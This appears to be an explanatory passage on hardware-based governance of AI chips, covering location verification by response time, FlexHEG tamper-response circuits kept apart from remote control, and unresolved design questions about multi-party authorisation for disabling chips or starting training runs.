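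The authority could also be limited to controlling where chips run. A chip could time how long an approved server took to answer a signal, and lock itself if the server was too far away. If the chip didn't identify itself, the server's owner could shut down a whole region but could not single out one newspaper's chips. The owner might get around this by refusing to answer anonymous signals. Chips that accepted servers run by several states would be safer from pressure to identify themselves.

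### A tamper response with no remote control

FlexHEG enclosures would have sensors that detect attempts to open them. The sensors would trigger a circuit that erases the chip's secret keys and, in some versions, blows many tiny fuses so the chip never works again. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit entirely separate from the processor that receives messages, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

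This limit is valuable and barely weakens enforcement. An intruder who stole every signing key could stop chips from working for a time, but could not order them to destroy themselves. Owners would still face false alarms, because a sensor set off by heat or vibration could permanently disable a lawful chip. If a whole batch had the same fault, a cooling failure could destroy thousands.

The separation does not prevent refused licences or harmful firmware updates. FlexHEG also has a version that only verifies what chips have done and can't stop them. That version would give governments no new power to disable anything, but a smuggled chip would keep running.

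### What nobody has designed yet

Ansari concluded in April 2026 that researchers had proposed shared authority over disabling but had not designed it in detail. He rates the technical side of remote disabling as needing research and the political side as speculative. He also found no prototype of a related idea, in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start. Open questions include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, how much delay the signatures would add, and what happens if a signatory doesn't respond. Petrie's paper on the embedded off-switch leaves the choice of authorising parties out of scope.

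A chip can't treat a signatory's silence as approval, because a smuggler could cause that silence by blocking messages. A government that is slow to respond, or in the middle of an election, therefore has the same effect as one that refuses to sign. The designers could lower *k* so that lawful chips needed fewer signatures, but a smuggler would then also need fewer friendly or corrupt signatories.
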